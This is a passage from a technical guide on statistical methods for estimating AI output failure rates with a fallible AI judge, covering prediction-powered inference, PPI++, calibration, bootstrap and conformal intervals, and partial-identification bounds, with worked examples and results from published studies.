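Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the share of failures in a random labelled sample as well as the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method in 2023, but survey statisticians already had an equivalent one. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues.

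### Subtracting the judge's average error

The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts or scores over all the outputs, measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample, and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average over all outputs − (judge's average − reviewers' failure rate, both in the labelled sample).

Suppose reviewers label 500 more outputs, drawn at random from the same population as the 10,000 in the running example. The true failure rate is 6%, so they would find 30 failures on average, but this time they find 36 (7.2%). The judge flags 14 of the same 500 (2.8%), so its rate is 4.4 points too low. The judge flagged 2% of the 10,000 outputs, and adding 4.4 points gives an estimate of 6.4%. This is closer to the true rate than the 7.2% from the labels alone.

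The judge flagged 2.8% of the labelled outputs but only 2% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains more failures than a typical one. PPI improved the estimate by subtracting this 0.8-point difference from the reviewers' rate.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of labels and any judge, even a miscalibrated one, whether the judge gives scores or verdicts. If the judge's long-run average is p, the first term averages p and the second averages p − θ, so p cancels and the difference averages θ. A judge that tossed a fair coin for each output would still give an unbiased estimate, though with a standard error of 2.5 points.

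For the correction to work, the labelled outputs have to be a random sample from the population whose failure rate the evaluator wants to know, and the evaluator has to finalize the judge before using the labels. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions until its judgements match these 500 labels, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on other outputs, and the correction will be too small.

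With n judged outputs and m labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / n + Var(judge − label) / m.

At a threshold of 0.5, the variance of the verdicts is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The judge's error is −1 for the 4.2% of outputs that are misses and +1 for the 0.2% that are false alarms, so the variance of the error is 0.044 − 0.04², or 0.0424. With 10,000 judged outputs and 500 labels, the standard error is 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.06 points for the labels alone. Using calibrated scores instead of verdicts reduces the variance of the error to 0.0362 and the standard error to 0.86 points.

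### Weighting the judge

Plain PPI can also have a larger standard error than an estimate from the human labels alone, although it is still unbiased. At a threshold of 0.2, the judge's many false alarms raise the variance of its error to 0.0744 and the standard error of the PPI estimate to 1.26 points.

A later version called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = reviewers' failure rate + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average in the labelled sample).

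A weight of 0 gives the labels alone and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages have the same expected value. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(judge, label) / [(1 + m/n) · Var(judge)].

At a threshold of 0.2, the best weight is 0.38, which reduces the standard error from 1.26 to 0.92 points. At a threshold of 0.5, the best weight is 0.82, and the standard error is also 0.92 points. Plain PPI beats the labels alone only if the best weight is above one half.

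*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that, with the best weight, the corrected rate never has a larger variance than the rate estimated from the labels alone. But the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same labels, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

The package that accompanies the original papers limits the weight to between 0 and 1, which can exclude the best weight. A weight above 1 is useful when the judge's scores vary too little, for example if they rise only from 0.05 to 0.10 while the true risk rises from 2% to 30%. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested the effect of the limit on data about forests, galaxies and incomes, and found that removing it reduced the error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size.

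### Learning the failure rate at each score

A weight stretches or shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The efficient estimator instead uses the labels to learn what each score means:

1. In the labelled sample, find the share of failures at each score.
2. Give every output, labelled or not, the share for its score, and average these numbers.
3. Add the average difference between the labels and these shares in the labelled sample.

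The last step adds nothing if the evaluator uses simple group shares, since these already match the labels on average. It protects the estimate if the evaluator fits another curve that doesn't match the labels on average.

Suppose 13 of the 14 flagged outputs in the sample of 500 are failures (92.9%), along with 23 of the 486 unflagged ones (4.7%). The judge flagged 214 of all 10,500 outputs. If each flagged output gets a failure probability of 0.929 and each unflagged one gets 0.047, the estimated failure rate is the average of these probabilities, 6.5%. PPI++ gives the same estimate if the evaluator estimates its weight from the same labels.

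Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when the judge returns only yes or no. This is because there are only two failure rates to learn, one for each verdict, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Maximum likelihood, which picks the failure rate and error rates that make the data most probable, is also equivalent. The estimator is called efficient because, in large samples, no other well-behaved method has a smaller variance given the same verdicts and labels.

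When scores are finer, learning the failure rate at each score can work better than using a single weight. The table compares the methods on the running example, with 500 random labels and 10,000 judged outputs. The last column gives the number of labels needed for an equally precise estimate without a judge. The raw scores are the five uncalibrated scores from the reliability table.

| Method | Judge's output | Standard error (points) | Equivalent labels |
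| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | none | 1.06 | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | verdicts, threshold 0.5 | 1.87 | 160 |
| PPI | verdicts, threshold 0.2 | 1.26 | 360 |
| PPI | verdicts, threshold 0.5 | 0.93 | 650 |
| PPI++ | verdicts, threshold 0.5 | 0.92 | 660 |
| PPI | raw scores | 0.93 | 650 |
| PPI++ | raw scores | 0.89 | 710 |
| Efficient estimator | raw scores | 0.86 | 760 |
| PPI | calibrated scores | 0.86 | 760 |

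At best, the judge's 10,000 scores improve the estimate about as much as 260 extra human labels would. The figure for the efficient estimator makes it look slightly better than it is, because the formula leaves out the error from estimating five failure rates from 500 labels.

### How many labels a judge is worth

The value of a judge depends on its correlation ρ with the reference labels. For PPI++ with the best weight, the variance is

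[θ(1 − θ) / m] × [1 − ρ² · n / (n + m)].

The first factor is the variance of the labels alone, and the second shows how much the judge reduces it. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the labels that a straight-line prediction from the judge's output would explain. In the running example, it is 0.26 for verdicts and 0.36 for calibrated scores. The judge's output can't explain the remaining variation, so only averaging over labels can reduce its effect.

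With unlimited judged outputs, the judge multiplies the value of each label by 1/(1 − ρ²):

| Correlation with the labels | Value of 100 labels with the judge |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.71 | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can do better unless it uses information about the outputs beyond the verdict.

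Once the judged outputs greatly outnumber the labels, judging more of them does little to reduce the standard error. In the example, with 500 labels and calibrated scores, the standard error is 0.90 points for 2,000 judged outputs, 0.86 for 10,000 and 0.85 for a million.

Divekar and Majumder tested this on shop searches, estimating the share of relevant products among the top four results. Labels for 30 queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 3,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.67, about as much as labelling 14 more queries would. With 60,000 judged queries, the standard error was 4.45 again. More judged data can't increase the variance if the weight is right, so the rise is probably due to chance or a poor choice of weight. Their advice that 3,000 judged queries are enough for 30 labelled ones agrees with the formula.

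### Comparisons with the error-rate correction

Chen and colleagues proved how the methods rank by variance for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. The efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and PPI++ with the best weight share the smallest variance, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. Using the human labels alone never gives a smaller variance than the first three methods, but it can beat plain PPI and usually beats Rogan–Gladen.

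The formulas also imply that, with plenty of judged outputs, the standard error of Rogan–Gladen is 1/ρ times that of PPI++. In the running example, the correlation ρ is 0.51, so the standard error should be about twice as large, which matches the 1.87 and 0.92 points in the table. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be five times as large.

Chen and colleagues then simulated sets of 2,000 outputs. They varied the rate being estimated from 10% to 90%, sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, and the number of labels from about 20 to 200, with 1,000 repetitions of each combination. The 90% intervals around the uncorrected count often missed the true rate, while those from all the corrected methods had roughly the intended coverage. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, the efficient estimator and PPI++ gave the shortest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those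 of plain PPI. When both were 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide.

Little of that advantage comes from the judge. At a true rate of 50%, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 has a correlation of 0.2 with the labels, so adding its verdicts to 100 labels gives at most the precision of 104 labels. PPI++ does well because it gives such a judge a small weight and relies mainly on the labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen always bases its estimate on the judge's verdicts. The simulations also provide little evidence about rare failures, since no rate was below 10%.

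The same paper tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. There were 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers used the human votes for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 votes, and hid the rest.

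| Method | Average width of 90% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but were almost useless because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. The first group had close to the intended coverage of 90%. Intervals around the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true rate for either judge on the Qwen pair. They almost always did for GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

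These results are a good reason to prefer PPI++ to Rogan–Gladen when the labels are a random sample. They are weaker evidence for using a judge at all, because the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, an interval computed from the human votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes split almost evenly, the standard formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, slightly narrower than the best intervals in the table. The judges predicted these users' choices poorly, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could not have helped much.

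### Calibrating scores before the correction

If the judge returns scores, an evaluator can recalibrate them on the labelled sample, then average the new scores over all the outputs. Van der Laan and van der Laan call this calibrated PPI and study two ways to recalibrate. The first fits a straight line to the labels, which is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The second, isotonic regression, gives the smallest large-sample variance of any correction that preserves the order of the scores. If the true failure rate never falls as the score rises, no other use of the scores can improve on that variance.

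Both versions use the same labels to fit the calibration and to correct the estimate, which introduces a small bias and makes the intervals too narrow when labels are scarce. In simulations with 20 labels, 95% intervals from the isotonic version contained the true rate only 81% to 87% of the time. Correcting each labelled output with a calibration fitted without it raised coverage to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but usually increased the error of the estimate. With so few labels, a straight-line calibration is safer than an isotonic one.

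The paper also tested the methods on two public collections of language-model responses with scores from several judge models. It used one to estimate each model's win rate with human raters. In the other, each item paired a correct and an incorrect response to a task such as a maths or programming problem, and the paper estimated how often the correct one came first. The table gives the average squared error with 100 labels.

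| Method | Human preference | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 0.00143 | 0.00201 |
| PPI with the original scores | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| PPI after fitting a straight line | 0.00139 | 0.00181 |

A squared error of 0.495 means that the estimate was typically off by 70 percentage points. Errors this large are possible only because some judges' scores range far outside 0 to 1. PPI is still unbiased with such scores, but its estimates vary too much to be useful. Fitting a line corrects the scale and removes the problem.

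The remaining gain over the labels alone is small, about 2% for human preference and 10% for correctness. So 100 labels with a judge were worth about 102 labels without one on the first task and 111 on the second. The gains were nearly the same with 400 labels. These are averages over many judges, and a good judge can help more. On maths problems, the share of correct responses rose from 8% in the lowest group of scores from the judge ArmoRM to 92% in the highest.

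In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) combine isotonic calibration with the same kind of correction, and can also account for features such as response length. Length is useful because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. They compared five system configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Calibration reduced the typical error from 8.3 to 2.2 points on a 100-point quality scale. Adding length increased the share of configuration pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but raised the typical error slightly, to 2.6 points.

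The "true" quality scores in this benchmark came from GPT-5, and human labels might be harder to predict. The benchmark still shows why an interval has to allow for uncertainty in the calibration. Intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the calibration on thousands of resampled datasets raised coverage to about 95%.

In a separate test on 9,999 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Landesberg and Narayan report 95% intervals of ±1.5 points for their method and ±13.6 points for Rogan–Gladen. This ninefold difference is surprisingly large. The judge's J averaged 0.41, which for an evenly split outcome implies a correlation of about 0.41 and Rogan–Gladen intervals about 2.4 times as wide, or somewhat wider with scores. Settings in which J was much lower may explain part of the gap. When they repeated the comparison under matched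 conditions, the typical errors were 0.9 points for their method and 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen, a ratio closer to the predicted one.

They also tested what happens when the labelled sample isn't random. The true share of positive cases was about 51%, but they chose labelled samples in which it was 30% or 70%. Their own method's estimates were then about 14 points too low or too high, respectively, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points. This happens because an output scored 0.30 is more likely to be a failure in a set where most outputs fail, so a calibration learned from a sample with too few failures gives estimates that are too low. Rogan–Gladen avoids this because it relies on sensitivity and specificity instead.

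### The limit for a judge no better than the model

Evaluators most want cheap judgements for the newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half in this situation. Their theorem applies when the share of the judge's verdicts that match the reference labels is at least one half but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are not failures. The squared correlation between verdicts and labels is then at most 0.5. By the formula for the value of a label, 100 labels with the judge therefore give at most the precision of 200 labels without it.

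This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. To escape the limit, a judge has to be more accurate than one that never flags anything, which is right 94% of the time if 6% of outputs fail. Even a judge that catches all 600 failures among 10,000 outputs doesn't escape the limit if it also flags 600 harmless ones, because it is also right 94% of the time. Its squared correlation with the labels is 0.47, so 100 labels with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 188 without it, which is close to the maximum.

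A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that flagged a random 6% of outputs would agree with the reference labels 88.7% of the time, and its hard count would be right on average. But its verdicts would contain no information about which outputs fail, so they couldn't replace any human labels. The evaluator would also have to label a sample to know that the count was right.

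Scores can save more labels than verdicts, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ with scores. For scores, the agreement rate is the one the judge would have if it called each output a failure with probability equal to its calibrated score. In the running example this rate is 92.8%, below the 94% of outputs that are not failures, so the limit of two applies, and the actual factor is at most 1.56. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model by this measure, the limit is four.

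The researchers calculated the largest possible savings factor on two benchmarks. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged the answers of six models. The factor exceeded two only for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than the judges, and was often far below two for the others. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as the labels, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its token probabilities instead of its chosen answers increased the factor for every model. The factor was then slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but still below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more capable than the judge.

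These models are old. The theorem applies whichever models are involved, but whether its condition holds could change. The exam questions are a hard case because a judge that can't answer a question can't recognise the right answer either. Many failures are easier to spot than to avoid. A judge might reliably recognise a threat in a reply, or run tests on a program it couldn't have written. Such a judge can make far fewer errors than the model it evaluates and save much more than half the labels. Dorner and colleagues name two other cases: tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge, and weaker models that companies deploy because they are cheap.

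## Putting an interval around the estimate

The standard errors in the last two sections measure how much a corrected rate would vary from sample to sample. An interval should also allow for errors that don't shrink as the judge scores more outputs. The table lists the main sources of uncertainty for a soft total in the running example, assuming the evaluator learned the failure rate at each score from 1,000 random labels.

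| Source of uncertainty | Rate it affects | Size in the example | Does judging more outputs reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which outputs were drawn | population | 0.14 points | yes |
| How uncertain judgements resolve | this set | 0.19 points | yes, if outcomes are independent |
| Finite labels | both | 0.60 points | no |
| Variation between judge runs | both | depends on the judge | only the part that is independent between outputs |
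| Systematic miscalibration | both | 0.90 points if the lowest score is wrong by 0.01 | no |

Variation between judge runs affects the estimated number of failures much more when it shifts every score in the same direction. Suppose that running the judge again changes each score by about 0.01, up or down. If the changes are independent, they almost cancel, and the total over 10,000 outputs moves by about one failure. If a reworded prompt or a new version of the judge raises every score by 0.01, the total rises by 100 failures. Judging more outputs wouldn't reveal such a shift, but scoring the same outputs with a few reasonable wordings of the prompt would.

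### What remains uncertain when scores are calibrated

If an output with a calibrated score of p counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, its contribution to the total has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero for scores of 0 and 1, and largest for a score of 0.50. If the outcomes are independent given the scores, the variances add up:

Var(number of failures) = sum of p(1 − p) over all outputs.

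In the running example, the 9,000 outputs scored 0.02 contribute 176 to the variance, the 800 scored 0.30 contribute 168 and the 200 scored 0.90 contribute 18. The total is 362, which gives a standard deviation of 19 failures. A 95% interval therefore runs from 563 to 637 failures, or about 5.6% to 6.4% of this set.

The interval is narrow mainly because we assume that the scores are calibrated. With the uninformative judge that gives every output a score of 0.06, the number of failures has a variance of 564 and a standard deviation of 24, so the interval is only slightly wider, from 5.5% to 6.5%.

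For the population rate, the evaluator needs the average score over all possible outputs but has scores for only 10,000. The scores have a variance of 0.0202, so the standard error is √(0.0202/10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. If reviewers labelled all 10,000 outputs perfectly instead, the standard error would be higher, at 0.24 points.

A fallible judge can do better than perfect labels because the soft total avoids part of the labels' variance. That variance, 0.0564, is the sum of the variance of the scores, 0.0202, and the average of p(1 − p), 0.0362, which comes from chance in how outputs with the same score turn out. The soft total avoids the second part only because the evaluator is assumed to know already that the population failure rates at the three scores are exactly 2%, 30% and 90%. For the judge that always answers 0.06, the same reasoning gives a standard error of zero, because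 knowing that this score is calibrated in the population means knowing the failure rate.

In practice, the evaluator estimates the three failure rates from labels. With 1,000 random labels, the standard error for the population rises from 0.14 to 0.62 points. Judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would lower it only to 0.60. The labels alone would give a standard error of 0.75 points.

### Errors that don't average out

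The sum of p(1 − p) is the right variance only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose many of the 800 outputs scored 0.30 repeat a few disputed medical claims. If one of those claims is false, every reply that repeats it is a failure, so the judge's errors on these replies go in the same direction. When any two of n outputs with score p have a correlation of r between their errors, the variance of the group's total is

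n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r].

A correlation of 0.01 raises the variance for the 800 outputs from 168 to 1,510, so they provide as much information about their failure rate as 89 independent outputs would. The standard deviation for the whole set rises from 19 to about 41 failures, which widens the 95% interval to between 5.2% and 6.8%. If the 9,000 outputs scored 0.02 also had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation for the whole set would be about 133 failures.

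A correlation this small is nearly impossible to notice in any pair of outputs, but it has the same effect as a failure rate that changes from one set to the next. For the group scored 0.30, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a true failure rate that varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Adding more outputs of the same kinds wouldn't reduce that variation.

Miscalibration shifts the whole interval. If the outputs scored 0.02 actually fail 3% of the time, there are 90 more failures than the soft total, a difference of nearly five of the original standard deviations. The true count of 690 is then far outside the interval of 563 to 637. Even labelling 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from this group would estimate its failure rate only to within about 0.9 percentage points, barely enough to detect the 1-point error.

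### Margins fitted on past estimates

An evaluator who has made many similar estimates can measure how far off they usually were. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues did this for SignalCount, the record-counting system described earlier. Its probabilities were nearly right overall but biased for individual criteria, and sampling more records doesn't reduce that bias. The researchers made ten estimates for each of 30 sets of records, using a different sample each time. The estimates for a set typically varied by about 8%, while the typical error was about 30%.

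SignalCount's interval therefore combines two quantities. The first is a sampling term, which assumes that the probabilities are right. If the system scores n of N records, and the probabilities have variance V and an average p(1 − p) of W, the variance of the error in the count is

N² · [(1 − n/N) · V/n + W/N].

The part with V comes from scoring only some of the records, and disappears when n equals N. The part with W is the sum of p(1 − p) again. In the paper's example, a hospital has 50,000 patients and the system scores 1,000 of them. It gives 50 of those a probability of 0.8 and the rest zero, so the estimate is 2,000 matching patients. The part with V has a standard deviation of 273 patients, and the part with W has a standard deviation of 20. For a 90% interval, the sampling term is 1.645 times the combined standard deviation, or about 450 patients.

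The second quantity is a margin for miscalibration. It multiplies the estimate by a factor below 1 for the lower end of the interval and by a factor above 1 for the upper end. The researchers chose these factors using past estimates with known true counts. For example, if an estimate was 2,000, its sampling term 450 and the true count 1,000, the lower end would have needed a factor of 0.725, because 2,000 × 0.725 − 450 = 1,000. For each end, they sorted the past estimates by how much widening each one needed and picked the factor that would have been enough for about 95% of them. This leaves a miss rate of about 5% on each side. The method, called split conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

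| Estimated rate | Factor for the lower end | Factor for the upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1% | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| Above 20% | 0.53 | 1.53 |

The system interpolates between these groups. For the hospital's estimated rate of 4%, the factors are 0.43 and 1.18, and the interval runs from 418 to 2,808 patients. The lower end is further from the estimate because SignalCount's errors at such rates are mostly overestimates.

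The intervals need the margins to reach their intended coverage. In a study of 209 estimates, nominal 90% intervals without the margins contained the true count only 54% of the time. Coverage was still only 71% when the system had scored every record, which removes sampling error.

An earlier version used the same pair of factors, 0.70 and 1.43, at every rate. It reached 91.4% coverage on customers whose data had helped to set the factors, but only 85.5% on customers left out of the fitting. The second figure comes from 200 random splits that kept each customer's data together. Refitting the calibration and using the factors in the table raised coverage on the left-out customers to 92.0% and made the intervals slightly narrower. Most of the gain came from the new factors, since refitting the calibration alone gave about 86.5%.

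The researchers also tried to remove the bias by re-estimating the match rate for each criterion and adjusting the probabilities to fit. This adjustment brought the sum of all estimates close to the true total but raised the median error from 29% to 67%. For this system, widening the interval worked better than correcting the estimate.

The interval is wide, typically 1.59 times the true count. Its coverage of 92.0% is an average over many customers and criteria, and for sets of 1,000 to 10,000 records it was 88.1%. If the judge in the running example were as unreliable from one task to the next as SignalCount's classifier, the same factors would give a 90% interval of about 2.1% to 7.7%, compared with 5.7% to 6.3% without margins. An evaluator needs factors fitted to their own judge, and the 95% rule requires at least 19 past estimates with known true rates in each group, which few evaluators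 have.

### What to resample in a bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces variance formulas with repeated calculation. The evaluator draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, so some outputs appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the estimate on the new dataset, then repeat both steps many times. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recomputed estimates. For the interval to be right, each repetition has to redo every random step that affected the original estimate.

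Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, resampled both the labelled and the unlabelled data 1,000 times, refitting the correction each time. In the running example, resampling only the 10,000 judged outputs would treat the calibration as known exactly and give a standard error of 0.14 points. Resampling the 1,000 labelled outputs as well, and refitting the calibration each time, would give about 0.62 points.

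How to redraw the labels depends on how the evaluator chose which outputs to label. Igiraneza and colleagues fixed the share of positives in their labelled sets in advance, so they kept it fixed in every repetition. If the evaluator labelled a random sample, the number of failures in it depended on chance, so the evaluator should redraw from all the labelled outputs together and let that number vary.

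The evaluator should redraw related outputs as a group. If the 10,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, that means redrawing prompts, each with all its answers. In the earlier example where 60 prompts always fail and the rest never do, this gives the correct standard error of 0.75 points for fully labelled outputs, while redrawing single outputs gives 0.24. Repeated judge runs on one output also belong in one group, because they aren't new outputs. If the claim is about new tasks or new customers, the evaluator should redraw tasks or customers. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues redrew customers and got an interval of 86.7% to 95.7% around their 91.4% coverage figure.

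To estimate the failure rate in one fixed set, the evaluator should keep the judged outputs the same and redraw only the labels. After each redraw, the evaluator refits the calibration and simulates a yes or no for each output from its new probability. With 1,000 labels, this gives a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points.

The bootstrap cannot detect a bias that affects all the data, whichever units are resampled. If every label comes from everyday requests but the judged outputs include attacks, every resample will also lack labels from attacks.

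### Intervals from small samples

The bootstrap also works poorly with little data, because it can only reuse what is in the sample. If reviewers labelled 90 outputs with a score of 0.02 and found no failures, every resample would also contain none, and the bootstrap would estimate that group's failure rate as zero with no uncertainty.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested many interval methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. For the difference between two systems graded pass/fail on the same items, no bootstrap method reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items. The paper advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and its software package, evalstats, uses other methods by default.

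One demonstration used a small language model to sort support tickets with eight different prompts. It compared the prompts on repeated samples of 20 tickets and treated the results on the full set of 120 as the truth. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between prompts 88% of the time. BCa bootstrap intervals, which adjust for bias and skew, contained it only 82% of the time.

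For a single failure rate from fully labelled outputs, the package uses the Wilson interval. This contains every θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of the observed share. With 2 failures in 30 outputs, the usual formula gives an interval from −2.3% to 15.6%. The Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 21.3%, so it excludes negative rates and allows for a much higher failure rate.

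The package also corrects for the judge's errors with PPI++. It reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and the paper recommends at least 30. In the paper's simulations, a judge was worth using when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels was at least 0.4, which made 100 human labels as informative as about 157 on average. Below 0.2, using a judge gained little or nothing. The judge in the running example falls between these thresholds, at 0.26 for its verdicts and 0.36 for its calibrated scores.

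Thirty labels are too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 6%, a random sample of 30 has a 16% chance of containing no failures, which would leave no data for estimating the judge's sensitivity.

Igiraneza and colleagues' method, Precise Quantifier, doesn't need the bootstrap. It divides the scores into eight bins and uses the labels to estimate how failures and non-failures are distributed across them. If a share a of failures and a share b of non-failures fall into a bin, the expected share of unlabelled outputs in that bin is θa + (1 − θ)b. The method finds which combinations of θ and bin shares are plausible given all the data. It then simulates how many outputs in each bin are failures, which gives an interval for the failure rate in the set itself. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, it works when the labelled sample and the unlabelled outputs have different failure rates,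 provided that the scores within each class are distributed the same way in both.

In the main experiments, the researchers varied the strength of the classifier and the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled sets. For each setting they created 1,010 test sets, with true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. All methods gave narrower intervals with more data or a stronger classifier. Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals, without losing coverage, when the classifier was strong and the labelled set was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. A classifier counted as strong if it scored a random positive above a random negative at least 86% of the time. The judge in the running example does this 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

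Using 16 or 32 bins could reduce coverage with very weak or very strong classifiers. Pushing all the scores upward made equal-width bins fail, because most outputs then landed in the same few bins. It didn't affect bins that each held the same number of labelled examples, because the order of the scores stayed the same.

These results provide little evidence about coverage when failures are rare. Only about a tenth of the test sets had a true rate below 10%, so coverage could be poor on those sets without lowering the average much. The labelled sets were also about half positive in most experiments, and the smallest contained 250 examples. A random sample of 250 outputs with a 6% failure rate has about 15 failures, compared with 125 in a balanced one.

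### Bounds when the judge's error rates are only roughly known

Sometimes the evaluator has no labels for the current outputs, only a general idea of how good the judge is. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) works out which failure rates are possible in that case. If the evaluator knows nothing about the judge, every rate from 0% to 100% is possible, because the verdicts could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that failures are at least as likely to be flagged as non-failures doesn't narrow this range, since both could still be equally likely to be flagged. A 95% interval that assumes nothing about the judge would have to cover the whole range at least 90% of the time.

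Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow the range. Suppose the judge flags a share p of outputs, its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. The flagged failures alone make up at least θa of all outputs, so θ can't exceed p/a. The flagged share is largest when the judge catches every failure and flags a share 1 − b of the rest, so p can't exceed θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

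(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. In the running example, the judge flags 2% of outputs. If the evaluator knows only that sensitivity is at least 0.25 and specificity at least 0.99, the failure rate is between 1.0% and 8.0%.

The lower end is far from the true 6% because minimum values alone don't rule out perfect sensitivity. Adding maximum values narrows the range. If sensitivity is between 0.25 and 0.35 and specificity is between 0.997 and 0.999, the extreme values give estimates from 4.9% to 7.6% under the Rogan–Gladen formula. These bounds reflect what the evaluator doesn't know about the judge, so judging more outputs can't narrow them. Random error in p adds further uncertainty.

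The individual scores can give a tighter bound on the failure rate than their average alone. Suppose the evaluator knows that failures have an average score of at least 0.35. The soft total is 6%, so the simple bound on the failure rate is 0.06/0.35, or 17.1%. The rate could reach that bound only if every other output scored zero, but the lowest score in the set is 0.02. Even if all 1,000 outputs scored 0.30 or 0.90 were failures, at most 212 of those scored 0.02 could be added before the average fell below 0.35, so the failure rate can't exceed 12.1%.

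The paper applies the bounds to 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxicity, 65.0% of which were toxic. Three language models judged them:

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6% to 78.9% |

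The bounds treat the measured error rates as minimum values. The true share must satisfy all three pairs of bounds, but here GPT-4's are the tightest at both ends, so the weaker judges' bounds don't narrow the range further. If two judges' bounds didn't overlap, at least one of the assumed minimums would be wrong. Replacing the measured error rates with cautious lower limits, to allow for the finite number of labels, widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%.

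All these bounds hold even if the judges make the same mistakes, unlike estimates from Dawid and Skene's model. But they depend on knowing which judge gave which verdict. If the evaluator had stored only the number of flags per response and the judges' average error rates, the range would be 34.8% to 73.1%. For another 28,194 responses, only the number of flags was available, and the bounds were 55.4% to 100%.

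An evaluator with some labels and limits on the judge's error rates can use both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, while restricting the last two to permitted ranges. These limits can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they came from the labelled sample, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true values. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of 60 labelled failures, the sensitivity estimate would be restricted to between about 0.24 and 0.37. The ranges narrow with more labels.

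Such limits help most in the extreme case where the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. In the running example, with 500 labels and 10,000 verdicts, the standard error would then fall from 0.92 to 0.43 points. But fixing the rates at wrong values creates a bias that more data won't remove. By the paper's formulas, assuming a false-alarm rate 0.1 points too high lowers the estimated failure rate by about 0.26 points, while the same error in sensitivity lowers it by less than 0.02 points. The false-alarm rate matters more because it applies to the 94% of outputs that aren't failures. If the assumed false-alarm rate is more than about 0.3 points too high, the evaluator would do better to estimate both rates from the labels.

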